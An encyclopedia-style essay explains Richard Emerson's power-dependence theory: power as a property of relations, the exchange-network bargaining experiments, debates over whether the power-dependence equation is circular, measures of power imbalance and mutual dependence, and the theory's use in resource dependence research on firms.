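# Power-dependence theory as a measure of power imbalance

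## The problem Emerson set out to solve

Power-dependence theory is a sociological account of power between people, groups and organisations. It claims that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. For example, an employer has power over a worker to the extent that the worker needs the job and would struggle to find another as good. Richard Emerson set out the theory in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), an article in the *American Sociological Review*. Sociologists have since built on it in many laboratory studies, and organisational researchers have used the same reasoning to study how firms and agencies manage their reliance on others for resources.

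Dependence is usually mutual. The employer needs somebody's labour, and may find this particular worker hard to replace. Emerson therefore treats the imbalance in the relation as the difference between the employer's power over the worker and the worker's power over the employer.

### Power over whom

Emerson wrote the article because he thought research on power had stalled. There were many studies of small groups and whole towns, but their findings did not accumulate. He judged that they had barely advanced the subject beyond the work of Max Weber, the early twentieth-century German sociologist, who had produced a typology of power but not the theory Emerson wanted. Emerson put much of the blame on the habit of calling a person influential or a group powerful, as if power were a trait like height. A researcher who takes such phrases literally asks who holds power in a town, ranks the residents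 by some yardstick and calls the ranking the town's power structure.

For his prominent study *Community Power Structure* (1953), Floyd Hunter relied on well-placed residents of an American city to identify its most influential people. Emerson sided with the political scientist Raymond Wolfinger, who had questioned in a 1960 critique whether a reputation for power is good evidence of power.

Emerson raised a more basic objection than doubts about the evidence, writing that "X has power" is "vacant" until we specify over whom. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, and these relations need not form a ranking. Suppose a shopkeeper can usually get her way with a wholesaler, the wholesaler with a haulage firm, and the haulage firm with the shopkeeper, because no other haulier will serve her street. Any ranking of the three by power will get at least one pair wrong.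 Emerson thought that power relations are frequently intransitive in this way, and if so, a ranking is the wrong way to describe them.

Emerson concluded from this that power is a property of the relation between two parties, not of either party alone. Personal traits, skills and possessions, including wealth, matter in some relations but not in others, so he left them out of his general theory. A rich man's money gives him power over a builder who needs work, but not over a neighbour who only wants quiet. Anyone who applies the theory to a real case still has to consider the money, as a reason why the builder needs the rich man. But Emerson argued that we cannot count it as power until we know who wants it and where else they could get it.

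Emerson accepted that a person can have power across a finite set of relations, as a mayor may have over contractors, officials and party members at once. But he wanted researchers to find out in each case whether that breadth came from the relations themselves or from a halo effect of reputation. He thought unlimited general power, over nobody in particular, was probably meaningless.

### Social exchange

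If power belongs to relations, a theory of power needs to describe what passes between the parties. Emerson drew on work that treats social life as exchange. George Homans (1958), in *Social Behavior as Exchange*, proposed that we view interaction between people as "an exchange of goods, material and non-material". He thought the idea was very old and already present in ordinary speech, as when someone says they got a great deal out of a friend. The goods include approval, company, advice and respect as well as money. On this view, a worker exchanges labour for pay and perhaps standing, friends exchange company and help, and a politician trades favours or policies for support. Emerson's own examples include a home builder who needs a loan, a child who needs a playmate, and nations that respect a treaty.

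Earlier writers had laid some of the groundwork for Emerson. Homans started from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which peck a target more often when pecking brings corn and less often once they are full. He argued that two people reinforce each other's behaviour in a similar way: each tends to repeat what is rewarded, each gives something up, and each values a further unit of any good less the more of it he is already getting. The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), had analysed how people's outcomes depend on one another, and Emerson credited them with emphasising the link between power and dependence much as he did. Peter Blau's *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964) came after Emerson's first article and incorporated part of it. Blau distinguished social from strictly economic exchange by the obligation it creates. Unlike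 a purchase, which has a price, a favour leaves a debt of no stated size, which the giver must trust the other to repay. Someone who keeps supplying benefits that others need gains power over them, unless they can give something in return, find the benefits elsewhere, take them by force or learn to do without. Homans expected the laws of psychology to explain social behaviour, but Blau, as the encyclopedia article *Social Exchange Theory* recounts, held that social structures have emergent properties that cannot be explained by studying their parts alone.

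Emerson remarked that the two ingredients of dependence, how much a party wants something and how available it is elsewhere, closely resemble demand and supply in economics. He kept the word "dependence" because it carries over more easily from one area of life to another. It applies to both a mortgage and a childhood friendship, with only a change in the motive that makes one party need the other. This wider scope makes measurement harder. As Homans had already noticed, economics has a "built-in numerical measure of value" in money, but most of social life has no such measure. It is hard to say, for example, by how much a child's need for a playmate exceeds the playmate's need for him.

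### From pairs to networks

Emerson's 1962 article dealt mainly with pairs, but one of its examples shows why a theory of pairs was not enough. Two children who have only each other to play with need each other equally. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with one of them. The other child now needs his old playmate more than the playmate needs him, although he has not changed and may never have met the newcomer. To explain what happens between two people, one has to know whom else each of them can turn to. Emerson ended the article by calling for work on more complex networks and suggested graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines that join them, as a tool.

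Emerson took up the task himself in two chapters that he wrote in 1967 and published in 1972. The first chapter rebuilt the theory on behavioural psychology, in the spirit of Homans. He then moved to exchange networks, which are sets of exchange relations linked so that a deal in one affects deals in another. He now also wanted to explain how social structures form and change, an aim closer to Blau's than to Homans's. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel note in *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of the experimental literature, that research on exchange became more formal from this point. A researcher could draw a diagram of who can deal with whom and use it to predict who will get the better terms, without knowing anything about the people in those positions.

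Karen Cook, a sociologist who collaborated with Emerson, began testing such predictions in the laboratory in the 1970s. Emerson had cited two experiments in 1962, but those used conformity as the sign of a group's power over its members. He had also insisted that no single measure is the proper one for a theoretical concept. That left room for another measure, and he and Cook chose to let people bargain.

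### The standard experiment

Most later work is based on a design that Cook and Emerson published in 1983 with Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi. The participants, usually strangers, sit at separate computer terminals. The experimenter randomly assigns them to fixed positions in a network that determines who may deal with whom.

Each linked pair has a pool of points to divide, commonly 24. The two exchange offers until they agree or time runs out. If they agree, each keeps the agreed share; otherwise, neither gets anything from the pool. Usually, a participant may close only one deal per round, so a person can end the round with nothing because the others have dealt with each other. Each new round starts with fresh pools, and a session has many rounds. *Exchange Networks*, an interactive computer demonstration by Phillip Bonacich (2011), still used 24 points and one exchange per round.

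Emerson defined power as a potential, which is what one party could get from another against the other's resistance, whether or not it tries. This potential becomes visible only when someone demands something the other would rather refuse. Dividing a fixed pool of points produces such demands, because every point one bargainer gains is a point the other loses. Suppose the people in one position average 17 points a deal and their partners average 7. The stronger side gets 5 points more than an even split would give it, and its partners would have preferred to keep them. The 10-point gap measures power use, the unequal benefit that a stronger party actually takes.

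The rest of the design is meant to make the gap interpretable. A point counts the same for everyone, so if the pools are of equal size, nobody has an obvious reason to want a deal more than anyone else. The positions differ in which other partners each person could deal with. Random assignment distributes shrewd or stubborn participants across the positions by chance, and averaging over many groups evens out most of the remaining differences. This procedure puts Emerson's 1962 criticism into practice, since a participant who does well in one position might have done badly in another.

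Repetition also matters because participants may not understand their own strength at the start, and in some versions the experimenter does not show them the network. They learn how strong they are by asking for more and seeing what happens. Bonacich's demonstration simulates a simple version of this learning, in which bargainers left out of one round offer others more in the next, and those who made a deal offer less. Emerson likewise expected parties to discover their power by exploring and testing it, without necessarily understanding the whole situation.

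One weakness of the measure is that points record only the power people use. Someone who could press for 20 of the 24 points may settle for 12 because an even split seems fair. To reduce this problem, Cook and her colleagues restricted what participants knew, so that ideas of equity would influence them less. Many later experimenters told participants the size of the pool, the shape of the network and their own place in it, and in those experiments a small gap in points could reflect fairness as easily as a small difference in power. Another weakness is that points cover only one channel of power, while Emerson deliberately defined power to cover all of them. He gave the example of a person drawn into crime by someone they depend on for love and respect, a form of influence that a division of points does not measure.

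### Deals and favours

The standard experiment also uses one particular form of exchange, *negotiated exchange*. The two parties settle the terms together and the agreement binds them, as when members of a team bargain over who will do which task. In *reciprocal exchange*, such as favours between neighbours, each party gives on its own initiative, without knowing whether, when or how much the other will give back.

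Inequality is easier to see in a bargain than in an exchange of favours. A single transaction shows whether a bargain is lopsided, because both shares are visible at once. Favours have to be followed over time, until it becomes clear that one person helps on most occasions and the other seldom does. The risks also differ, because a negotiator may fail to secure a deal but knows what she will receive once she has one, while someone who does a favour may get nothing back.

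Experimenters who want to study reciprocal exchange therefore need another design, in which participants choose each round whether to benefit someone, without making offers. For a long time few used one. As *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* points out, the classical exchange theorists had left bargaining out of their theories, and most of their successors then studied only bargaining with binding agreements. As a result, much of the evidence for Emerson's theory fits it awkwardly, because neither the playmates in his example nor the courting couple he used to illustrate an unequal relation make binding agreements.

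The mismatch matters because the form of exchange affects the outcome. Linda Molm and her colleagues report in *Power, Trust, and Fairness* (2003) that reciprocal exchange produces weaker power use and more trust than equivalent negotiated exchange. The gap in points between two bargainers in the standard experiment is therefore likely to overstate how unequally two friends would benefit from each other, even if the friends had the same alternatives as the bargainers.

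## Dependence, and why it is said to equal power

Emerson wanted to explain how much the stronger of two bargainers could take, whereas a gap in points between them shows how much the stronger one did take. People who deal with each other usually each want something that the other can help them get. Each therefore has a motive to influence the other, and can do so by granting or refusing help. Emerson inferred that A's power over B lies in B's dependence on A.

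Emerson defined dependence and power separately. A's dependence on B, written D(AB), rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B can help A reach, and falls with the availability of those goals outside the relation. Motivational investment, or value for short, is how much A wants what B controls. Availability is how easily A could get the same thing elsewhere, most often from other people, and Emerson said the cost of getting it there must be counted. A vacancy in the next town makes an employee less dependent on her employer if the journey is cheap, but hardly less so if the fares would use up her wages.

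A's power over B, written P(AB), is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, had already defined power as one party's maximum possible influence over another, and had described influence as a contest between a push and a resisting force. Weber, too, had counted a capacity to overcome resistance as power whether or not anyone uses it. Herbert Simon and Robert Dahl objected to this, according to the encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power*, but Emerson kept the potential in his definition. He then joined the two terms in a pair of equations:

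P(AB) = D(BA)

P(BA) = D(AB)

The letters change places because A's power depends on B's need, and B's power on A's need.

French and Raven had listed several bases of power, including the ability to reward. Emerson expected readers to think he had described only the ability to reward. He said his notion of dependence was general enough to cover most, if not all, of the list, though threats are a doubtful case.

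His argument also needs a condition he did not spell out. As *Interpersonal Power* points out, A must be able to give or withhold something according to whether B complies. A fishing captain depends on the lighthouse keeper, but the keeper cannot darken the lamp for just one captain who has refused him a favour, so this dependence gives the keeper very little power over the captain. For the equations to hold, dependence must include only benefits that the other party can withhold selectively.

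### A home builder and a loan agency

Emerson illustrated dependence with a man (B) who needs a loan from an agency (A) to build a home. Suppose B would pay up to $60,000 in interest (an invented figure) rather than give up the house. If A is the only lender, it could charge him any amount up to $60,000, even though he wants to pay less.

If the builder learns that the plot is noisier than he thought, he values it less, and the most he would pay drops to $50,000. He then depends less on the agency, so the agency has less power over him.

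With the value back at $60,000, the availability can change instead. Another agency opens and offers the same loan for $42,000 in interest, plus $3,000 in fees and travel. The builder wants the house as much as before, but he will now pay A no more than $45,000. If the new agency's fees and trouble cost him $20,000 instead, its loan would come to $62,000, and he would depend on A exactly as much as he did before the new agency opened.

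None of these changes affected the other equation. The agency wants interest, and how much it needs this borrower depends on who else is applying. If many others are, it loses almost nothing by turning him away, so he cannot press for a lower charge. He can bargain when the agency has idle money, because it then has more reason to keep him. Emerson later used the same agency to describe a monopoly, in which many builders depend on one lender and the lender depends little on any one of them.

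The example also shows why it is hard to say how value and availability combine. Dependence here is the smaller of two amounts: what the builder would pay rather than go without, and what he would pay elsewhere. While the rival's loan costs $45,000 in all, a fall in the builder's valuation from $60,000 to $50,000 does not change what A can charge, but a fall to $40,000 does. Emerson wrote that the precise joint function is "an empirical question" and that he could specify only the direction in which each factor works. He therefore did not intend a formula when, in the same passage, he called dependence "directly proportional" to value and "inversely proportional" to availability. Taken literally, those words mean dividing value by availability, so that every fall in value would reduce dependence, unlike in this example.

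The theory can therefore rank some parties by dependence without measuring how dependent each one is, but it cannot rank every pair. If two borrowers have the same alternatives, the one who wants the loan more is more dependent, and if they want it equally, the one with fewer alternatives is. If one borrower wants the loan more but also knows more lenders, we cannot rank them using Emerson's definition until we work out how much extra wanting offsets an extra lender. Measuring imbalance numerically also requires a common scale for both parties' dependence, so that one can be subtracted from the other.

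Value and availability also influence each other over time. Emerson asked whether a baseball team prizes its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find. He thought scarcity was decisive, and that people come to see a role as important after they have had trouble filling it. If so, a researcher who makes something scarcer may also make people want it more, and will then struggle to tell which change increased their dependence. Emerson conceded that when a group depends on a member, value and availability are too closely fused to separate clearly.

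### From resistance to favourable terms

Emerson's 1962 definition of power is hard to apply because he required any measure of power to refer to a change in B's conduct that A's demand brought about. If a manager tells her staff to stay late and they stay, we can credit her with power only if we know that they would otherwise have gone home. *What B would otherwise do*, a critique of organisational theory, raises this problem about Dahl's similar definition, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. According to the article, organisational theorists usually did not know what B would otherwise have done and relied on untested and ideologically biased assumptions.

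Exchange researchers later defined power as the potential to obtain favourable outcomes at the other's expense. *Social Exchange Theory* quotes a 1974 version in which Emerson and Cook described A's power as the ability to lower the ratio of what A gives to what A gets. The loan agency has power in this sense if it can get more interest for each dollar it lends.

This definition is much easier to apply. A researcher can read the terms of a deal without guessing how reluctant anyone was to accept them. It also covers cases in which the stronger party demands nothing. The owner of the only spare room in a crowded town may wait while travellers outbid each other, and get excellent terms without having to overcome anyone's refusal. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, note that by the use of power, Emerson essentially meant the amount of exploitation, "however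 brought about".

The newer definition excludes some ordinary cases of power. A parent who makes a child swallow bitter medicine overcomes a good deal of resistance but gains nothing at the child's expense. A zealous official may force people to attend ceremonies that do nothing for him. The definition suits trade better than command, which is a real drawback for anyone interested in rulers, who often want obedience more than better terms. It also still needs a baseline, since outcomes are favourable only by comparison with something. An even split of the points is an obvious choice in the laboratory, but there is no such obvious dividing line in a marriage.

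### Is the equation circular?

A sceptic could complain that Emerson's equation is true only because of how he uses words. Set out in steps, the complaint is:

1. A has power over B to the extent that B would give way to A.
2. Our evidence that B depends on A is that B would give way to A.
3. The same evidence therefore fixes both sides of the equation, and no observation could show them to be unequal.
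4. So the equation tells us nothing about the world.

The first premise fairly summarises the 1962 definition and roughly fits the later one. The second is true of some versions of the theory. *A More Integrated Exchange Theory*, a teaching page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, reproduces a textbook account that defines power as the potential cost that one actor can induce another to accept, and dependence as the potential cost that an actor is willing to accept within a relationship. The sceptic is right about this version, because the two sides of the equation describe the same fact, once from each actor's side.

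Some applied research also treats the equation as a definition. *Exchange Interdependence and Interfirm Interaction* (1994), a marketing study that follows Emerson, treats the asymmetry in two firms' dependence as the power advantage and tests how it relates to influence, conflict and performance. This is a reasonable way to study the effects of imbalance, but the results cannot confirm that dependence produces power, because the study assumes that it does.

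The second premise is false of the 1962 article, because Emerson defined dependence by value and availability, and we can investigate both without watching anyone give way. For example, we can count the lenders in a town and get quotes from them before the builder signs anything. The third premise therefore fails too, and the lighthouse example shows how power and dependence might differ. Emerson also wrote that power is "equal to, and based upon" the other's dependence. People do not usually say that a thing is based on itself, so he seems to have meant more than a definition.

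Emerson called his equation of power with dependence a premise, and he used it much as a mathematician uses an axiom, to derive other claims. Researchers can test it through what follows from it. The equals sign is still a problem, because dependence has no natural unit. If we choose the unit so that a builder's dependence on his lender matches the resistance the lender can overcome, our choice of unit makes the two equal. The equality would become a factual claim if a scale fitted to builders and lenders also predicted how much resistance landlords could overcome in their tenants, but Emerson offered no such scale. The testable part of his equation is therefore the claim that A's power over B rises with the value B puts on what A controls and falls as B finds it easier to get elsewhere.

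He ended the article with six findings from two experiments that bear on this claim, but he gave no numbers and did not describe the procedure. Four of the findings concern conformity, which he used as a measure of a group's power, and the other two concern coalitions. Members conformed more when they had invested more in the group, and less when other groups accepted them. Because the evidence of dependence is separate from the evidence of power, these findings could have contradicted the claim.

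Another finding gives the theory less clear support. Highly valued members conformed strongly only if other groups valued them too, although the theory implies that people with good alternatives should conform less. Emerson presented the finding as support, arguing that a group gives special prestige to members it might lose, they come to value the prestige, and the group gains power over them. This is plausible, but if the value of what a group offers can rise whenever alternatives become more available, the theory can accommodate either high or low conformity among people with good alternatives. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to measure the prestige separately.

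The later bargaining experiments are a stronger reply to the sceptic, because the experimenter sets the alternatives first and observes the shares afterwards. The definitions of the terms do not guarantee that people with more partners will get larger shares. The experimenter also knows what B would earn from the pool without a deal, which largely solves the problem of knowing what B would otherwise do.

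The reply supports the claim that power depends on the availability of alternatives, but it gives less support to the claim about value, which the standard design holds equal. It also does not show that power equals dependence, because any formula in which better alternatives increase power would predict a larger share for the bargainer who has them.

The theory also relies on an assumption about behaviour. Samuel and Zelditch argue that its basic theorem holds only if people use all the power they have, or if the theorem describes the structure of a relation rather than what people do in it. They report that Cook and Emerson (1978) assumed full use when working out where bargaining would settle. Without that assumption, an experimenter who finds a smaller gap than expected can always say that the stronger side held back. Neuhofer and colleagues list emotions, commitment, trust, fairness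 and status among the influences on exchange, and any of these could be the reason. A test of the theorem is therefore informative only if the experimenter decides beforehand which of these influences matter, or varies them separately.

Emerson had another way to defend the theory against conflicting results, because he held that different measures of the same concept need not agree, even in the same situation. If a group's members conformed more as their alternatives improved but also got better terms from the group, he could have kept the theory and blamed one of the measures. The bargaining experiments are evidence against the charge that the theory is empty, but they test a narrower claim than Emerson's original one.

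### Unknown alternatives

The researcher in those experiments knows everyone's alternatives, but people outside the laboratory often do not know their own. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and a firm across town that she has never heard of would pay her $34. Emerson defined dependence by the availability of a goal "to A", which leaves open whether a job she does not know about is available to her.

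The imbalance between the playmates in his example can affect them even if they don't understand it. But the child with two friends is actually playing with the newcomer, so he needs his old friend less. The bookkeeper doesn't know about the other job, so it doesn't make her need her current one any less, and she may well accept if her employer cuts her pay to $28.

One repair is to count the effort of finding out about an alternative among its costs, as Emerson's wording allows. An employer who hides what other firms pay then increases his power by making the search harder. The repair also explains why an employer can lose his advantage by using it, since a pay cut may finally prompt the bookkeeper to read job advertisements. It works less well if she never looks because she is convinced that nobody else would hire her, even if looking would be easy.

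Samuel and Zelditch give reasons to expect such errors. People form expectations about power from hearsay, experience with similar people and the traditions they grow up in, as well as from direct experience. Samuel and Zelditch criticise earlier work by Samuel Bacharach and Edward Lawler for tying perceived power too closely to people's real resources and alternatives, which leaves out the effect of a reputation for power. We therefore need to say whether we are counting the alternatives people believe they have or the ones that exist. The bookkeeper's beliefs about her alternatives show what she will put up with this month, while her actual alternatives show what she could hold out for if she knew about them. People can also overestimate their alternatives. A worker who wrongly thinks he has another job lined up will refuse demands he would be wise to accept.

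People can also be unaware of how much they value something. Emerson counted rewards "unconsciously obtained" as part of dependence. A widower may think he visits a café for the coffee and discover only when it closes that he went for the company. By Emerson's definition he depended on the café all along, but if an interviewer had asked how much he needed it, he would have understated his dependence.

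### Wants that the stronger party has cultivated

Emerson's definition counts people's wants regardless of where they came from. If a king persuades his nobles that titles are the only real mark of success, nobles who once ignored titles will do as he asks in the hope of getting one. The theory implies that his power over them has grown, which seems right because he can get more out of them than before.

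The equation leaves out how the king did this. He taught the nobles that titles matter, and they never resisted the idea, so he had no resistance to overcome. By the 1962 definition, the most consequential thing he did was therefore not a use of power, although it created much of the power he has now.

Emerson came close to this problem when he described *cost reduction*, in which a weaker party's values change so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. He suggested it might explain the submissive and "painless" loss of freedom he saw in members of low castes. He stressed that this change does not necessarily reduce the imbalance. But an observer who looks for resistance will find less and less of it, and may conclude that little power is involved. The definition based on favourable outcomes works better here, because the unequal terms are still visible after the weaker party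 has stopped minding them.

Dependence can also fall because people stop wanting something. A landlord can no longer use promises of land to control a tenant farmer who has given up hope of owning any. On Emerson's definition, the farmer has become less dependent on the landlord, and the imbalance between them has shrunk. That is accurate as far as the landlord's promises go, but the farmer is no better off. Emerson linked the lowered aspirations of oppressed people to this kind of withdrawal. A smaller imbalance may therefore mean only that the weaker party has given up hope.

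Pratto (2020) describes the same tradition in terms of needs. On this account, party A has power over party B if B needs things from A that B cannot get elsewhere. Replacing wants with needs changes the conclusion in both examples. The farmer still needs land, so the landlord still has power over him. The nobles do not need titles, so the king's titles give him no power over them, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that they obey him. Wants are a better guide to what people will do, while needs better show how bad their position is. Using needs also means that someone else may have to decide what a person needs.

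### Many poor alternatives against one good one

"Availability" could mean how many alternatives a person has or how good they are. Samuel and Zelditch summarise the theory as if the number matters, with dependence falling as a person gains alternative sources. In Emerson's 1972 restatement, as quoted in *Social Exchange Theory*, dependence varies inversely with the "comparison level for alternative exchange relations". This phrase draws on Thibaut and Kelley's term for the standard set by a person's other options, roughly the best outcome available elsewhere.

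Suppose the bookkeeper, who earns $30 an hour, could take any of ten other jobs at $15, while a colleague on the same pay has one other offer, at $28. If both care only about pay, their employer could cut the bookkeeper's wage by almost $15 before she would do better by leaving, but could cut her colleague's by only about $2. Each can hold only one job, so how far the employer can cut depends on her best alternative, and the bookkeeper's nine additional offers at $15 make no difference.

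The number of alternatives starts to matter when they are uncertain. If each application has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the bookkeeper has about a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one of the ten jobs. If anyone who quits and finds nothing earns nothing, her expected fallback is about $14.60 an hour, while her colleague's single chance at $28 is worth $8.40. The bookkeeper, with her many poor alternatives, is now the less dependent of the two, at least if neither minds risk.

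The number of alternatives also matters when people can combine them. A bakery that loses its one large customer may replace it with twenty small ones, and someone who loses a close friend may find some of what she misses in several acquaintances. None of these replacements is a good alternative by itself, so a researcher who considered only the best one would overstate how dependent the bakery had been on that customer.

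## Measuring imbalance, and telling it apart from mutual dependence

The bakery needs its large customer, but the customer also needs bread. Emerson called the difference between their powers A's "power advantage" over B, or the power imbalance between them:

P(AB) − P(BA)

Under his two equations, this is the same as D(BA) − D(AB). Suppose a tenant's dependence on her landlord is 8 on some scale and his dependence on her is 2. The imbalance is then 6 in his favour, or −6 if we calculate it from her side.

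Emerson also averaged the two dependences, and called the result the cohesion of the relation:

[D(AB) + D(BA)] / 2

Later researchers usually call this mutual or joint dependence. Some use the sum instead of the average, but both rank relations in the same order. The mutual dependence of the tenant and the landlord is 5.

### Why one number is not enough

Emerson compared two balanced relations to show that subtracting one person's dependence from the other's leaves out how much they depend on each other. One was between Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, accomplices in a 1924 murder, and the other was between two casual friends. If we score each accomplice's dependence on the other at 9 and each friend's at 1, the imbalance is zero in both relations. But Leopold and Loeb could each get the other to do things that no casual friend would agree to. Emerson concluded that balance does not cancel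 power out, and suggested we might even say the relation itself controls both people.

The average is also not enough by itself. Two business partners who each depend on the other at 5 have the same mutual dependence as the tenant and her landlord, but neither partner has an advantage. With both numbers, we can work out each party's dependence. Adding half the imbalance to the average gives the tenant's 8, and subtracting half gives the landlord's 2.

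Imbalance and mutual dependence can rise together. If housing becomes scarce while the landlord falls behind on his mortgage, her dependence might go up to 12 and his to 4, which raises the imbalance and the average to 8 each. Dependence cannot fall below zero, so the imbalance can never be more than twice the mutual dependence, and people who barely need each other cannot have a large power imbalance. A researcher who finds more conflict in relations with large imbalances should therefore check whether the parties also need each other more, since people who do may have more to quarrel about.

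### The equal-dependence split

To predict how much the stronger party could get in bargaining experiments, Emerson and Cook used the equal-dependence split, the division at which each side gains the same amount over its best alternative.

Suppose A and B have V points to divide. A could get *a* points elsewhere and B could get *b*. If A's share is *x*, she would lose *x* − *a* if the deal fell through, and this is her dependence on B at those terms. B would lose (V − *x*) − *b*. Setting the two losses equal gives:

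*x* − *a* = (V − *x*) − *b*

*x* = *a* + (V − *a* − *b*) / 2

A and B each get the value of their own best alternative, plus half of what is left in the pool after both values are subtracted.

Now suppose the pool is 24 points, and the alternatives are worth 12 to A and 4 to B. The alternatives add up to 16, which leaves 8 to share equally. A gets 12 + 4 = 16 points and B gets 4 + 4 = 8. The table compares this settlement with two others.

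| Points for A and B | A's dependence | B's dependence | Imbalance in A's favour | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 and 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 and 4 | 8 | 0 | −8 | 4 |

At an even split, A gets no more from B than she could get elsewhere, so she risks nothing by asking for more. B would lose 8 points without the deal, so he has good reason to give way. Each point he gives up makes the deal worth one more to her and one less to him. At 16 to 8, they would both lose 4 if it fell through. If she held out for 20, she would have 8 points to lose and he would have none, so he could push back.

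Once the terms have adjusted, dependence looks equal and the imbalance shows only in the shares. A researcher who measures dependence when A is already getting 16 points will find that both parties would lose the same amount, and may conclude that neither has an advantage, even though A is getting twice as much as B. If the division is 20 to 4, B will seem to be the stronger party.

The same thing can happen outside the laboratory. Suppose the only hospital in a town has cut its nurses' pay until it is barely better than what they could earn in shops. If we ask the nurses how much they would lose by leaving, they will truthfully say they would lose little, because the hospital has already taken most of what their dependence allowed. To see the imbalance, we have to ask what they would lose by leaving if the hospital paid a benchmark wage, such as the rate in towns with several hospitals.

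Anyone measuring imbalance therefore has to choose a benchmark division and state it. If the benchmark is an even split, the imbalance is *a* − *b*, the difference between the two alternatives, which is 8 in the example. The parties' shares at the equal-dependence split differ by the same amount, so an experimenter can check one against the other. Outside the laboratory, an employer and a union may disagree about the benchmark wage, and will then disagree about who has the advantage. Mutual dependence is the same whatever the benchmark, because moving a point from one party to the other leaves the sum of their gains unchanged. The last column of the table is therefore the same in every row.

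The equal-dependence split matches the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational bargainers would choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. In the example, the gains must add up to 8. Gains of 4 and 4 give a product of 16, gains of 3 and 5 give 15, and more unequal gains give less, so Nash's solution is also a split of 16 to 8. Nash derived his solution from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, without using a theory of dependence. In networks of more than two people, each person's alternatives depend on other bargains, so the split is harder to calculate.

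### Comparing one person's gain with another's

In an exchange with Emerson and his colleagues in 1983, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn objected that equal dependence relies on comparing gains between persons. B would lose 8 points and A would lose none, but this shows that B needs the deal more only if a point matters as much to her as to him. If A is poor and B is rich, 4 points may matter far more to A. Many economists doubt that such comparisons have a factual basis, because people's choices show how much they want one thing compared with another, but not whether they want it more than somebody else does.

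The objection affects the predictions as well as the interpretation. Suppose the experimenter pays A two cents a point and B one cent. If equal dependence means equal gains in points, the split is still 16 to 8. If it means equal gains in money, A should get only 14⅔ points, because each of her points is worth twice as much as one of B's. Nash's solution remains 16 to 8, since doubling A's gains doubles every product and so the same division still gives the largest one. The two solutions therefore agree only when both parties' gains are in units we are willing to treat as equal.

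We could avoid the comparison by expressing each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could gain. A and B could each gain at most 8 points over their alternatives. At 16 to 8, each gets half of its maximum gain, however much the experimenter pays either of them for a point. The prediction about where bargaining will settle therefore doesn't require a comparison between persons.

But with this repair, we can no longer measure mutual dependence. When two parties divide a fixed pool, the two fractions add up to 1 however the pool is divided and however much is at stake, so Leopold and Loeb would get the same total as two casual friends. To keep both of Emerson's numbers, we have to put the two parties' needs on one scale and accept that the comparison is partly our decision. This comparison is easier to defend for two firms that both care about profit than for a parent and a child.

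Researchers also disagree about whether to subtract the dependences or divide them. If one pair's dependences are 10 and 8 and another's are 4 and 2, the difference is 2 in both pairs, but the ratios are 1.25 and 2. According to Wu, a well-known study of mergers by Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Jan Piskorski uses the ratio of the stronger party's power to the weaker's. A ratio has the advantage of staying the same whether we measure both dependences in dollars or cents. But it is undefined at the even split in the example, where B's dependence is 8 and A's is 0. The difference also fits the theory better, because half of it is the number of points that should change hands before the two dependences are equal.

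Researchers face a similar choice in measuring mutual dependence, and some multiply the two dependences instead of adding them. Dependences of 9 and 1 have the same sum as 5 and 5, but a much smaller product (9 against 25). The product may seem the better measure because a relation that matters to only one party is hardly mutual, but it also gives 9 and 1 the same score as 3 and 3, although the first pair has more at stake in total.

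### Equal power and commitment

Emerson called the average of the two dependences "cohesion", which implies that people who need each other more will stick together more, though he said the definition could be refined. In *Commitment in exchange relations*, Lawler and Yoon (1996) proposed that cohesion depends on how equally power is shared as well as on the total. They argued that people with a lot of total power over each other, in roughly equal shares, should make deals more often. Successful deals make them feel good, and this leads them to see the relation as a unit that is worth something in itself.

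Lawler and Yoon tested this in three laboratory experiments and reported support for it. They measured commitment by whether participants stayed with a partner despite attractive alternatives, gave the partner token gifts, and contributed to a new joint venture. If someone turns down a better offer out of attachment to a partner, calculating her dependence from the points she could earn elsewhere understates how much she needs that partner. Emerson's definition of dependence can cover this attachment because it includes any reward the relation provides, but the standard calculation from points cannot.

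In a further experiment, reported in *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations*, Lawler and Yoon (1998) examined networks that contained both equal-power and unequal-power relations. Cohesion developed through emotion in the equal relations but not in the unequal ones. Giving the whole network a shared group identity made people in central positions exploit those at the edges less, but it did not affect the cohesion of individual pairs. So a pair may need each other a great deal and still not become attached if one is much more powerful. This counts against using the average alone to measure cohesion, but not against using it to measure how much the two need each other.

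### Dependence between firms

Organisational researchers have applied Emerson's ideas to firms mostly through *resource dependence theory*, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). It holds that organisations depend on resources that others control, and that managers try to reduce this dependence to survive and keep their autonomy. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, trace the theory's account of power to Emerson and illustrate it with General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors depended on Fisher for car bodies that it could not readily buy in volume elsewhere, and Fisher depended on General Motors because no other buyer took nearly as much of its output.

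The least constraining response for managers in this position is to find another supplier. They can also form a joint venture, or give one of the supplier's executives a seat on the board in the hope of winning the supplier's support. The most constraining option is to merge with the supplier, which brings the dependence inside one organisation.

Much of the early evidence came from data on whole industries, and Davis and Cobb explain why this is risky. Pfeffer and Salancik had reported that competitors shared directors more often in concentrated industries. But American law has banned this since 1914, and Davis and Cobb say there are no true cases. They think the apparent cases most likely came from broad industry categories, such as a chemicals category that included both drug companies and perfume makers.

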